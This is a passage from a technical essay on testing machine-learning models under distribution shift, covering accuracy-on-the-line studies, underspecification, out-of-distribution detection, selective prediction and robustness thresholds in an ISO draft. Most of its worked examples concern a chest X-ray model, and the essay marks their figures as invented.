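If a producer knew why the sepsis model did worse at some hospitals, it could use data on a new hospital's patients to predict the model's performance there, and the interval would shrink. The nine-hospital study suggests that differences in the rates of sepsis, cancer and other illnesses may be part of the reason. But these factors tend to occur together, and nine hospitals are too few to separate their effects. The producer can do more by choosing test sites that differ as much as the boundary conditions allow, and by publishing the result for each site instead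 of the average. A small rural hospital could then look for the site most like itself, and run its own silent trial before relying on the alarms.

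## Whether ordinary test accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

Testing at many hospitals is expensive, and a producer with ten candidate models would have to test all ten. It would be cheaper to release the candidate with the best ordinary test score, meaning its score on held-out data from the same sources as the training data. The argument for doing this has four premises:

1. The test score ranks the candidates correctly for new data from the same distribution.
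2. Models that are more accurate on that distribution are generally also more accurate on shifted data.
3. This pattern holds for the producer's own candidates and for the shift that the released model will meet.
4. The producer only needs to know which candidate is best, not how well it will perform.

There is good evidence for the first two premises, but it is much less certain that the pattern holds for a given set of candidates and a given shift. A producer that has set a tolerance also needs to know how well the model will perform, not just that it will do better than the other candidates.

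### Rebuilding ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Researchers had compared models on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for almost a decade, so the leading models might have led only because they were best adapted to those images. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could, drawing images from the same sources and giving the labellers the same instructions, and collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

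Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a straight line summarises the results well:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}}=1.11\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}-20.2\%$$

By this formula, a model with 70% accuracy on the old images gets 57.5% on the new ones, and a model with 80% gets 68.6%. The better model's lead grows from 10 points to 11.1. If later models had scored well because of repeated tuning on the old test set, their lead should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder, because accuracies nearly returned to their original levels when they used only the easiest images they had collected.

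This is strong evidence that reusing the test set had not distorted the ranking of models. It is weaker evidence that the ranking would hold at a new hospital, where the data would differ far more than two sets of photographs from the same website do. The ranking was also less stable among models with similar accuracy. The ImageNet model that had been fourth, 0.4 points behind the leader, came first on the new images.

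### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern under larger shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its ordinary accuracy. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so they stretched both axes with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function used in randomised smoothing. In many cases the points then lay close to a straight line:

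$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}})+b$$

The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted performance that the line accounts for.

| Shift | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to the rebuilt ImageNet | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10 with simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images to later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Animal photographs to new cameras, pretrained networks | 66 | 0.881 |
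| The same, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Miller and colleagues also varied model size, training time and the amount of training data for CIFAR-10 and several other datasets. These changes moved a model along the line but not off it. A producer who raises ordinary accuracy in one of these ways can therefore expect accuracy to rise under these shifts too.

The correlation did not hold for the tumour images from the WILDS benchmark, where the shifted data come from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. This case resembles the X-ray model more closely than the others do, because both involve medical images, two classes and an unfamiliar hospital. The correlation is therefore best supported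 for photographs and satellite images, and the X-ray producer can't rely on it.

### Effective robustness

Where accuracy does follow a line, a model can score better on shifted data just because it is better in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced a measure that separates the two. They fit a curve $\beta$ to ordinary models, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect at each level of ordinary accuracy. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it exceeds that expectation:

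$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\bigr)$$

An invented example can use the line for the rebuilt ImageNet as $\beta$. Model A scores 80% on the old images and 68.6% on the new ones, exactly as the line predicts, so its effective robustness is zero. Model B scores 75% on the old images and 66% on the new ones, where the line predicts 63%, so its effective robustness is 3 points. A is still more accurate on the new images, so a producer who expects images like the new ones in deployment should release A.

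Effective robustness is more useful for judging a training technique than for choosing a model. Even for that purpose it isn't enough, because a technique can lower both accuracies while raising $\rho$. Suppose B came from a model that scored 78% on the ordinary test and 66.4% on the new images before its producer applied the technique. The technique then lowered accuracy on the new images by 0.4 points. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy on the new images relative robustness. In their test on neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the relative robustness of those based on ResNet-50 averaged −8.5 points.

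Across 204 ImageNet models, most techniques meant to improve robustness gave no effective robustness on natural shifts, and performance on synthetic changes such as noise predicted robustness to natural shifts weakly at best. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which raised effective robustness by one or two points for some models and not at all for others.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

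Training starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet for *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), using the same data, code and settings and changing only the seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so two copies picked at random would typically differ by almost 3 points.

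Ordinary accuracy did not help identify the copies that did better on corrupted data. For every corruption in the comparison, the confidence interval for the correlation between ordinary and corrupted accuracy included zero. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary held-out data. When those models behave differently on other data, the producer gets one of them by chance.

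The effect of the seed depends on the shift. On ObjectNet's photographs of objects from unusual viewpoints, the standard deviation across seeds was only 0.2 points. But ten versions of a system that detects diabetic eye disease, which differed only in the random starting point of their final training phase, varied more in AUC on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test set. The smaller number of images from that type of camera did not easily explain the difference.

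These results are compatible with accuracy on the line, because the line describes models whose ordinary accuracies range widely. Suppose the line has a slope of 1.1 and each model's shifted accuracy scatters around it with a standard deviation of one point. If two models are 10 points apart on the ordinary test, the one with the higher score should lead by about 11 points under shift, and chance will almost never reverse the order. A producer's last few candidates are usually closer to half a point apart. For two models that close, the expected lead is 0.55 points, and the one with the lower test score will do better under shift about 35% of the time.

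### When a better score goes with worse performance

Ordinary test accuracy and accuracy under shift are sometimes negatively correlated. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, point out that in such cases, researchers who select models by ordinary test accuracy will necessarily miss the ones that do best under shift. These researchers would also find little evidence of the negative correlation, because they have already discarded the models that would show it.

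Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify one way this can happen. It requires wrong labels in the training data and features that are irrelevant to the task. A network that fits every training example, including the mislabelled ones, has to use the irrelevant features to memorise the wrong labels. The weights it gives those features may do little harm on ordinary test data, but their effects can add up if a shift changes many of the features at once.

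For example, suppose a linear model flags an image if its score is positive, and one patient's score is 2. The model also gives a weight of 0.05 to each of 100 irrelevant features. At a new hospital, each of these features falls by 0.5. This changes the score by $-100\times0.05\times0.5=-2.5$, to −0.5, and the model misses the patient. With only 20 such features, the score would have stayed positive at 1.5.

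Sanyal and colleagues tested this on satellite images in which the type of object correlated with the region of the world. They trained more than 400 networks. When they corrupted each label with a probability of 0.5 and the networks fitted the training data perfectly, higher ordinary accuracy went with lower accuracy under shift. With clean labels, the two accuracies were positively correlated. The correlation was weaker but still positive when the networks did not fit all the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early.

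Few producers would accept labels that bad, so the experiment shows that a reversal is possible but not how common it is. More data would not necessarily prevent a reversal. In a simulation with noisy labels, larger training sets raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy under shift. An X-ray producer who extracts labels automatically from old medical reports should check a sample by hand and be wary of a candidate model that fits the training labels perfectly.

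### How a benchmark can hide the problem

Large benchmarks rarely show reversals. One reason is that a benchmark can still contain the shortcut it should expose. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from the research institute Stanford HAI, describes a collection of chest images in which patients with a collapsed lung often had a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube after the diagnosis, so a model that looks for tubes recognises patients who have already been diagnosed.

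In an example with invented figures, 80% of the collapsed-lung patients in the training hospital's archive have a tube. Network A relies on tubes and detects 98% of the cases with a tube but 50% of the cases without one. Network B uses the lung's appearance and detects 85% of the cases in each group.

| Where the images come from | Patients with a tube | A's sensitivity | B's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
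| Training hospital's archive | 80% | 88.4% | 85% |
| Second hospital's archive | 80% | 88.4% | 85% |
| Emergency department, before treatment | 0% | 50% | 85% |

Testing on the second archive would produce the same ranking as testing on the first, so the producer would choose A. The producer would find out that A is the wrong choice only by testing on images of untreated patients.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive the conditions under which a shift exposes such a shortcut, and show that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed accuracy on the line, so they conclude that these datasets are unsuitable for testing whether a model avoids shortcuts. According to Stanford HAI, they advise preferring benchmarks without this pattern.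 A producer needs test data that break the link between the shortcut and the disease in ways that the boundary conditions allow, whatever pattern a public benchmark shows.

Averaging over a test set can also hide a reversal in part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 networks on four collections of chest X-rays to tell normal images from those with any abnormality, and tested them on a fifth collection. The correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over the whole fifth collection, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images that made up 77% of it.

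Both figures can be true because the gain on the remaining images outweighs the loss on the subset. Suppose a stronger network is 2 points less accurate than a weaker one on the 77% and 20 points more accurate on the other 23%. Overall accuracy then changes by $0.77\times(-2)+0.23\times20\approx+3$ points, and a producer who looked only at the total would see an improvement.

An algorithm chose the subset to make the correlation as negative as possible, so there may be no hospital with this mix of patients. But the correlation was also negative for networks not used in the selection, including networks of different designs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero in subsets of the hardest images. It is less clear what the selected images have in common. Of these images, 68% were of patients with certain findings in the lining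 of the lung, compared with 61% in the full collection, which is too small a difference to explain much. In a set of drawings and photographs of everyday objects, the algorithm found a reversal in only a small fraction of the images, so the problem varies greatly between datasets.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A producer may get images from a new hospital long before it gets the diagnoses. Several methods estimate accuracy from such unlabelled images, and each relies on an assumption in place of the missing labels.

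Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence in 2022. For the X-ray model, confidence could be the distance between an image's score and the threshold for flagging it. The model gets 60 of its 1,000 labelled test images wrong, so the producer sets a cut-off $t$ so that exactly 60 of the 1,000 have confidence below it. If 110 of 1,000 images from the new hospital have confidence below $t$, the estimated accuracy there is 89%.

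The model will get some of the 60 least confident images right and an equal number of more confident images wrong, so the total is still 60 errors. The method assumes that these two numbers are also equal at the new hospital. If a new detector leaves a bright mark that the model confidently mistakes for a lesion, the misclassified images stay above the cut-off and the accuracy estimate is too high.

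Another approach compares models with each other. If two networks disagree about whether a patient is ill, one of them must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. If networks trained with different seeds are well calibrated as a group, their rate of disagreement tracks their error rate on ordinary data. Being well calibrated as a group roughly means that when 80% of the networks flag an image, the patient is ill about 80% of the time.

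Copies of a network can disagree much less often than they are wrong. In D'Amour and colleagues' results, pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of ImageNet images, while their average error rate was 24%. On ObjectNet, they disagreed on 51% and were wrong on 74%. Disagreement rose with the error rate, but a producer who used it to estimate that rate would have been too low by about a third on both datasets, because networks trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes.

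Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use disagreement indirectly. They found that when accuracy on shifted data follows a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks does as well, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Agreement requires no labels, so the producer can fit the line to agreement and apply it to accuracy. If the fitted line has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.3 (invented values), the X-ray model's 94% becomes

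$$\Phi\bigl(0.9\,\Phi^{-1}(0.94)-0.3\bigr)\approx 86\%$$

The producer can use unlabelled images to check whether agreement lies on a line, but it needs labels to check whether accuracy lies on the same line. If all its networks have learned to rely on chest tubes, they may give the same wrong answer for untreated patients.

No method of this kind can work for every shift. Two hospitals could have identical sets of 1,000 images, in which the model flags 50 images with the same kind of faint shadow. At one hospital the shadow is active tuberculosis in all 50 patients, and at the other it is an old, healed infection. If the model gets 890 of the other 950 images right at both, its accuracy is 94% at the first hospital and 89% at the second. Any method that uses only the images, the model and the old labelled data has the same inputs at both hospitals, so it must give the same estimate, which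 will be wrong by at least 2.5 points at one of them.

For the same reason, a change in the images doesn't by itself show that accuracy has fallen. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on networks that make predictions from tables of data, reports experiments in which the inputs shifted without harming accuracy. It therefore proposes estimating the loss from a separate signal, which requires additional assumptions. Estimates made without labels are useful for deciding which hospital to investigate first, but they depend too much on untested assumptions to show that a model is within its tolerance.

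### Choosing between candidate models

A producer can rank models correctly from ordinary test scores and still misjudge how they will perform after release. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) tested fake news detectors on topics absent from their training data. The better detector's F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.81, and a simpler one's fell from 0.98 to 0.70. The gap between them grew from less than one point to almost eleven, which neither ordinary score had indicated. Much of the loss came from the fixed decision threshold and a change in the share of fake articles. The better detector's ranking of articles declined much less.

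The X-ray producer can reasonably use the ordinary score to drop candidates that are far behind. If three candidates score 94%, 93.7% and 84%, the third is unlikely to be the best at a new hospital unless the other two depend on a shortcut that fails there. The first two differ by three images in 1,000, so the producer should treat them as tied and choose between them using data from other hospitals.

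The producer can also run all the candidates it would otherwise throw away on labelled images from one held-out hospital. It can then plot their sensitivity there against their sensitivity on the ordinary test, first for all patients and then separately for groups such as treated and untreated patients. If the best candidates on the ordinary test do worst on untreated patients, they probably depend on signs of treatment. Retraining the leading candidate with several seeds would show how much of its result was luck.

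The producer cannot tell from any of this whether the released model will keep its sensitivity within three points of 90%. To find out, it must test the model on labelled images that have the shift in question, using the exact weights and threshold that the hospital will receive.

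## Recognising inputs outside the stated conditions

A system can be acceptable even if its model is fragile, because the producer can add software that recognises images the model handles badly, withholds the predictions and passes the images to a radiologist. ISO's draft standard allows for this by counting organisational measures as a way to achieve robustness. Under the draft, if an operator is meant to take over in certain circumstances, the tests can focus on whether the system detects those circumstances.

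Suppose (with invented figures, as in all the X-ray examples here) that the X-ray model would find only 40 of 100 ill patients whose images violate the boundary conditions. The software recognises 90 of those images, and a radiologist finds the disease in 90% of them. The model processes the other 10 and finds four. The system's sensitivity on unsuitable images is then

$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.4=85\%$$

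If the software recognised only half of the images, the result would be 65%, so the producer has to measure the software as carefully as the model. The calculation also assumes that a radiologist is available and that the images the software fails to recognise are no harder for the model than the rest.

### Declared conditions and unfamiliar images

The simplest recogniser is a list of rules. An X-ray file usually records the patient's age, the detector and the view, so the software can reject children, unlisted detectors and side views. The producer can test these rules like any other program, with patients aged 17 and 18, a missing date of birth, or a detector whose name changed in an update. The rules depend on accurate records. If a clerk types 1996 instead of 2016 as the birth year, a ten-year-old passes as an adult of 30. Rules also can't reject an image for something the file doesn't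 record, such as a missing part of a lung.

A statistical detector measures how much an image differs from the development data, without using the declared conditions, so it can catch inputs that nobody thought to list. Researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. In eye clinics, for example, photographs of the outside of the eye and even chest X-rays can end up among the retinal images, according to *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). But the detector will probably accept a 17-year-old's chest X-ray, because it looks like an adult's.

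| | Looks like the development data | Looks different |
|---|---|---|
| **Meets the conditions** | Typical adult | Adult with a rare deformity of the chest |
| **Violates the conditions** | 17-year-old | Knee X-ray filed as a chest X-ray |

The age rule flags the 17-year-old but accepts the adult with the deformity and the misfiled knee. A good detector flags those two and accepts the 17-year-old. Hodge and colleagues make the same distinction for a European car's traffic sign detector. A Chinese sign is outside the stated domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but the model may not have learned it.

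### How a detector scores an image

Many detectors use the model's confidence. A classifier calculates a number $z_k$, called a logit, for each class $k$ and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The confidence is the largest of these:

$$\max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The detector flags an image if the model's confidence is low. With two classes, logits of 3 and 0 give a confidence of 95%, but so do logits of 10 and 7, because confidence depends only on the difference between them. The energy score also reflects how large the logits are. It uses the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, which is about 3.05 in the first case and 10.05 in the second. A small value suggests that the image is unfamiliar. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison in which no such score was best for every dataset and model, though plain confidence did best overall.

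Confidence does not separate unfamiliar images from difficult ones. The X-ray model may give an uncertain score to a faint early lesion of a kind common in its training data, yet give a knee a score of 0.01, clearing it with 99% confidence. Large logits are not a reliable sign of familiarity either. *CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict patients' survival from scans, defines unsuitable scans by recorded settings such as exposure time. Those scans tended to produce larger logits than ordinary ones, so a detector that relies on large logits would rank them as more familiar. Since the scanner records these settings, a rule could check them directly.

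Other detectors measure distance in feature space. The features are the numbers that a network calculates just before its final output, often several hundred per image. If $h$ is the list of features for a new image, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the features in the development data, the Mahalanobis distance is

$$D(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how features vary together. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second is larger because development images almost never combine a high value of one feature with a low value of the other. Another method measures an input's distance to the nearest development images and requires no assumption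 about the shape of the distribution.

Distance does not reveal an unusual image if the network's features do not capture what makes it unusual. Hodge and colleagues call this the feature gap. Two objects can differ in meaning but have similar texture or shape. For instance, a network trained to find lesions may not preserve signs of a patient's age, because they are of little use for that task.

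### Two metrics, and what they leave out

A detector's AUC measures how well it ranks unsuitable images as stranger than suitable ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that the AUC stays the same whether unsuitable images make up half of the total or one in a thousand.

The other common metric, FPR95, is the share of suitable images that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of unsuitable ones. Some papers reverse the roles, setting the threshold so that 95% of suitable images pass and reporting the share of unsuitable images that also pass. The two versions can give very different results for the same detector. Suppose strangeness scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for suitable images, and with mean 3 and standard deviation 2 for unsuitable ones. The detector's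 AUC is 0.91, but its FPR95 is 61% under the first version and 25% under the second. A producer comparing published figures has to check which version each paper uses.

A small difference in AUC can also come with a large difference in false alarms. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists results for OpenMax, an older detector, on a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. When the unsuitable images were similar photographs, OpenMax had an AUC of 86.9% and an FPR95 of 48.1%. When they were handwritten digits, the AUC was only 3.6 points higher, but the FPR95 fell to 23.3%.

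### How many alarms a day

A hospital needs to know how many images its radiologists will have to check. Suppose it takes 400 chest X-rays a day, two of them unsuitable, and the detector can run at either of two thresholds:

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable images flagged | 95% | 60% |
| Suitable images flagged | 10% | 1% |
| Correct alarms a day | 1.9 | 1.2 |
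| False alarms a day | 39.8 | 4.0 |
| Unsuitable images missed | One every 10 days | Four every 5 days |

At the strict threshold, only one alarm in 22 is correct, and handling the alarms takes about two hours a day at three minutes each. For half of the alarms to be correct at 95% detection, the detector could flag no more than about 0.5% of suitable images.

Rules for the declared conditions reduce the number of unsuitable images that reach the detector, so an even smaller share of its alarms is correct. If the rules catch three quarters of the unsuitable images, one reaches the detector every two days. At the strict threshold, the detector still raises about 40 false alarms a day, and only one alarm in 85 is correct. The producer should therefore test the detector on images that have already passed the rules. A test set full of side views would overstate the detector's usefulness, because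 a rule catches those images better.

### Withholding uncertain predictions

Suitable images can also be too difficult for the model. In selective prediction, the system gives an answer only when a reliability score $s(x)$ reaches a threshold $t$, and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong:

$$\text{coverage}=P\bigl(s(X)\ge t\bigr),\qquad R(t)=P\bigl(\text{wrong}\mid s(X)\ge t\bigr)$$

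The X-ray model gets 60 of its 1,000 test images wrong. If its least confident answers contain most of the errors, the trade could look like this:

| Images withheld | Errors among them | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 35 | 90% | 2.8% |
| 300 | 50 | 70% | 1.4% |

The radiologist reads about three images for each error removed in the first 100, and about 13 for each error removed in the next 200. Selective error, like accuracy, counts missed patients and false alarms equally. If the first 100 images include 50 ill patients, five of whom the model would have missed, the model misses 15 of the remaining 150 ill patients. Its sensitivity on them is still 90%, although its accuracy has risen from 94% to 97.2%.

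These rates are estimates from a finite test. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, study how much labelled data a producer needs to guarantee precision, here the share of answers that are correct. They call such a guarantee a certificate, but it concerns an average over many cases, unlike a proof that no perturbation changes the answer on one image. If the system answers $n$ labelled cases and gets $E$ wrong, it earns the guarantee when

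$$\sum_{i=0}^{E}\binom{n}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i}\le\gamma$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest error rate allowed and $\gamma$ the accepted risk of a false guarantee. With $\alpha=10\%$ and $\gamma=5\%$, 29 answers without an error are enough. Real systems make errors, so they need more data. If the true error rate is 5%, the producer needs 179 answered cases for an 80% chance of obtaining the guarantee. A separate guarantee for each of 50 groups, with the same overall risk, takes 450 cases per group, and if the true error rate is 9%, it takes 13,407.

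Priye and colleagues also measured how much a stricter precision target reduces coverage. For a skin lesion classifier with 86% accuracy, the guaranteed system could answer every case at a precision target of 80%, but only 52% of cases at 90%. For a language model choosing which software tool to call, coverage fell from 79% to 17%. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so another model could give a different result.

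### When the mix of inputs changes

The guarantee holds only while new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. To test what happens when they don't, Priye and colleagues used requests to a digital assistant. A network has to match each request to one of a list of known purposes, but some requests are out of scope, meaning they match none. The experiment compared eleven scenarios, using five trained networks with 30 repetitions for each network.

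When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the total, the old policy's precision fell to 75.3%, below the study's default target of 90%. Reweighting the labelled data with the exact new proportions raised precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated proportions, it answered 68.7% of requests at 86.7% precision, which still missed the target. The estimated version is more realistic because a producer will rarely know the exact proportions.

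In other scenarios, the researchers kept the inputs the same but turned some confident correct answers into errors. This imitates concept shift, where the relation between input and label changes. Since each input is as common as before, every weight is 1 and reweighting leaves the policy unchanged. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector also misses the change, because the images look no stranger than before.

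Only new labels can reveal such a change. When it affected 5% of the cases eligible for alteration, recalibrating on new labels brought precision to 91.3% with 51.7% coverage. At 10%, the system did not qualify for the guarantee in any repetition and abstained on every case. A monitor with labels for 5% of traffic detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. A real change might be easier to detect than these artificial errors if it were concentrated in one recognisable group of patients.

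### What a detector can learn from suitable inputs alone

Developers usually have plenty of suitable inputs but cannot collect every kind of unsuitable one. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask when suitable inputs alone are enough to train a detector. They call detection learnable if some algorithm approaches the best possible performance as its training data grow, for every distribution of unsuitable inputs under consideration.

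If unsuitable inputs make up a share $\alpha$ of the total, the error of a detector $h$ is

$$R^{\alpha}(h)=(1-\alpha)R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is its error on suitable inputs and $R^{\text{out}}$ its error on unsuitable ones. Learnability requires that the lowest possible value of $R^{\alpha}$ equal the same weighted sum of the lowest $R^{\text{in}}$ and the lowest $R^{\text{out}}$. Suppose the X-rays of 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds look exactly alike. Accepting them all makes $R^{\text{in}}$ zero, and rejecting them all makes $R^{\text{out}}$ zero, but no detector can do both. The better choice depends on how many of the patients are 17, and images of adults contain no information about that. Overlap between suitable and unsuitable inputs therefore makes detection unlearnable in this setting.

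Removing the overlap is not enough to make unsuitable images reliably detectable, because any finite set of development images leaves gaps where unsuitable images could lie. Fang and colleagues proved this under certain conditions on the detector. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extended the result to algorithms of any kind, even with no fixed limit on the number of development images.

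Both papers also give conditions under which detection is learnable. If every unsuitable image is more than a known distance $\tau$ from every suitable one, the detector can accept anything within $\tau$ of a development image and reject the rest. It then never accepts an unsuitable image, and it wrongly rejects fewer suitable ones as the development data grow. Garov and Chaudhuri prove a similar result for separate distributions if either one varies smoothly. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable when the unsuitable images differ clearly from suitable ones in both content and style, but that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

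Knee X-rays plausibly meet the distance condition, but X-rays of 17-year-olds almost certainly don't. These theorems are about guarantees across whole families of distributions, so a detector may still work well on a particular hospital's images. The producer can find out only by testing the detector on unsuitable images.

### Whether the tests use easy outliers

The choice of outlier images used in the test largely determines the result. Researchers distinguish near outliers, which resemble data within the stated conditions, from far ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), for example, uses diseases absent from training as near outliers and images from a different dataset as far ones.

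*A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for its detector on 50 suitable scans and 50 outliers. The outliers were photographs, X-rays and non-medical images, which hardly resemble a brain scan. The paper acknowledges that the test lacks harder cases, such as brain scans from another type of machine or with visible defects. The sample is also small. One error in 50 is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval extends to almost 11%. For a hospital with 400 images a day, that interval ranges from almost no false alarms to more than 40 a day.

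Developers can also tune a detector on known outliers. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) found that results can vary widely with the choice of tuning outliers, especially for detectors with many adjustable settings. In lung cancer imaging, *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) describes separate detectors for anticipated problems, such as a blood clot in the lung. Each is designed to work best when the real problem resembles its training outliers. Since nobody knows what the next scan will contain, the paper recommends averaging several detectors by default.

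*CLASP* (2026) evaluates a detector for chest X-rays on three groups of outliers: adult X-rays with other findings, children's X-rays and everyday photographs. A producer of a chest X-ray model could use the same groups and report each separately, because the photographs alone could make an average over all three look good. The producer could also leave at least one kind of outlier out of the data used to tune the detector.

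A detector can score poorly on near outliers because the test itself is flawed. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) shows that supposedly new classes can leak into the data used to fit a detector, which then treats them as familiar. Such a leak can reverse a study's conclusion. The paper proposes checking whether a classifier trained with labels separates the new classes from the familiar ones almost perfectly while the detector does much worse than it should. This check identified 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean tests. The objection about easy outliers still holds for tests that use only photographs, but producers need to check hard tests for leaks before rejecting a detector.

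### What safety guidance asks for

Hodge and colleagues, who review safety assurance for autonomous systems, recommend setting measurable requirements for the detector when specifying the system. A requirement should give a maximum false alarm rate at a required detection rate, rather than ask for "a robust OOD detector". For the X-ray software, the requirement could be that the rules and the detector together flag at least 95% of images in each unsuitable category (children's X-rays, side views and other body parts) while rejecting at most 1% of suitable images.

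ISO's draft describes out-of-distribution detection as flagging inputs "completely out of" the system's data distribution. A producer could satisfy that description by testing only on unrelated inputs, such as photographs of cats, so the requirement should also name near outliers, which fall just outside the distribution.

A detector that meets its requirement does not by itself make the system safe. Hodge and colleagues warn against taking "out of distribution" to mean "unsafe", because a model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. They also say the design should specify what happens after an alarm, such as a handover to a person or a safe fallback. The producer therefore has to test the handover too, including at night, when no radiologist may be available to read the image.

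Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring individual inputs as well as groups of inputs over time. If the share of flagged X-rays rises from 1% to 3% within a month, the hospital may have a new machine or a failing detector plate, even if a radiologist finds nothing wrong with any single image.

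## How much loss is acceptable, and who decides

The methods described so far all produce numbers, such as a three-point drop in sensitivity or a 2% failure rate, and somebody has to decide whether those numbers are good enough for release. In principle, the producer's tolerance determines whether they are, and ISO's 2025 draft standard on statistical methods contains a simple rule for applying that tolerance.

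### The rule in the draft standard

The producer chooses a threshold before the test, and the model counts as robust if the result is below it. The draft applies this rule to three kinds of result: the performance drop, the share of test cases that fail, and the estimated probability that a random change to the input violates the requirement. Each verdict covers only the property under test, so the X-ray model can be robust to noise and still fail on tilt. The producer must also evaluate each part of the domain against its own threshold. It could allow a larger drop on portable machines than on fixed ones if it can justify the difference.

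The draft gives no figures for acceptable loss. Producers have to base the threshold on the task, the domain, the use case, existing knowledge and good practice. The draft could hardly be more specific, since it covers both speech recognisers and X-ray software, but it leaves the hardest part of the decision to the producer.

The rule could still change, because no final edition seems to have appeared. ISO closed the vote on the draft on 28 April 2026, and StandICT.eu, a European service that tracks standards, lists it as a draft on its page *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 AI — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*.

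### Limits on the drop, the level and the worst group

Suppose the limit is a 5-point drop in sensitivity under noise of a given strength (these figures, like all those for X-ray models, are invented). Model A fails because its sensitivity falls from 96% to 90%, while Model B passes because its sensitivity falls only from 80% to 78%. A hospital that relied on this test would buy the worse model, since A finds 16 more of every 100 ill patients than B on clean images and 12 more on noisy ones.

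Dividing the drop by the starting value doesn't help, because A loses 6.3% of its sensitivity and B only 2.5%. The producer can instead set a minimum level under noise, say 87%. A then passes and B fails. It can also require a minimum level in every group of patients, which matters for a third model, C, whose good average hides poor results on portable machines:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
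| Sensitivity on clean images | 96% | 80% | 91% |
| Sensitivity with noise | 90% | 78% | 89% |
| The same, portable machines only | 84% | 76% | 70% |
| Drop below 5 points | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| At least 87% with noise | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| At least 80% on portable machines | Passes | Fails | Fails |

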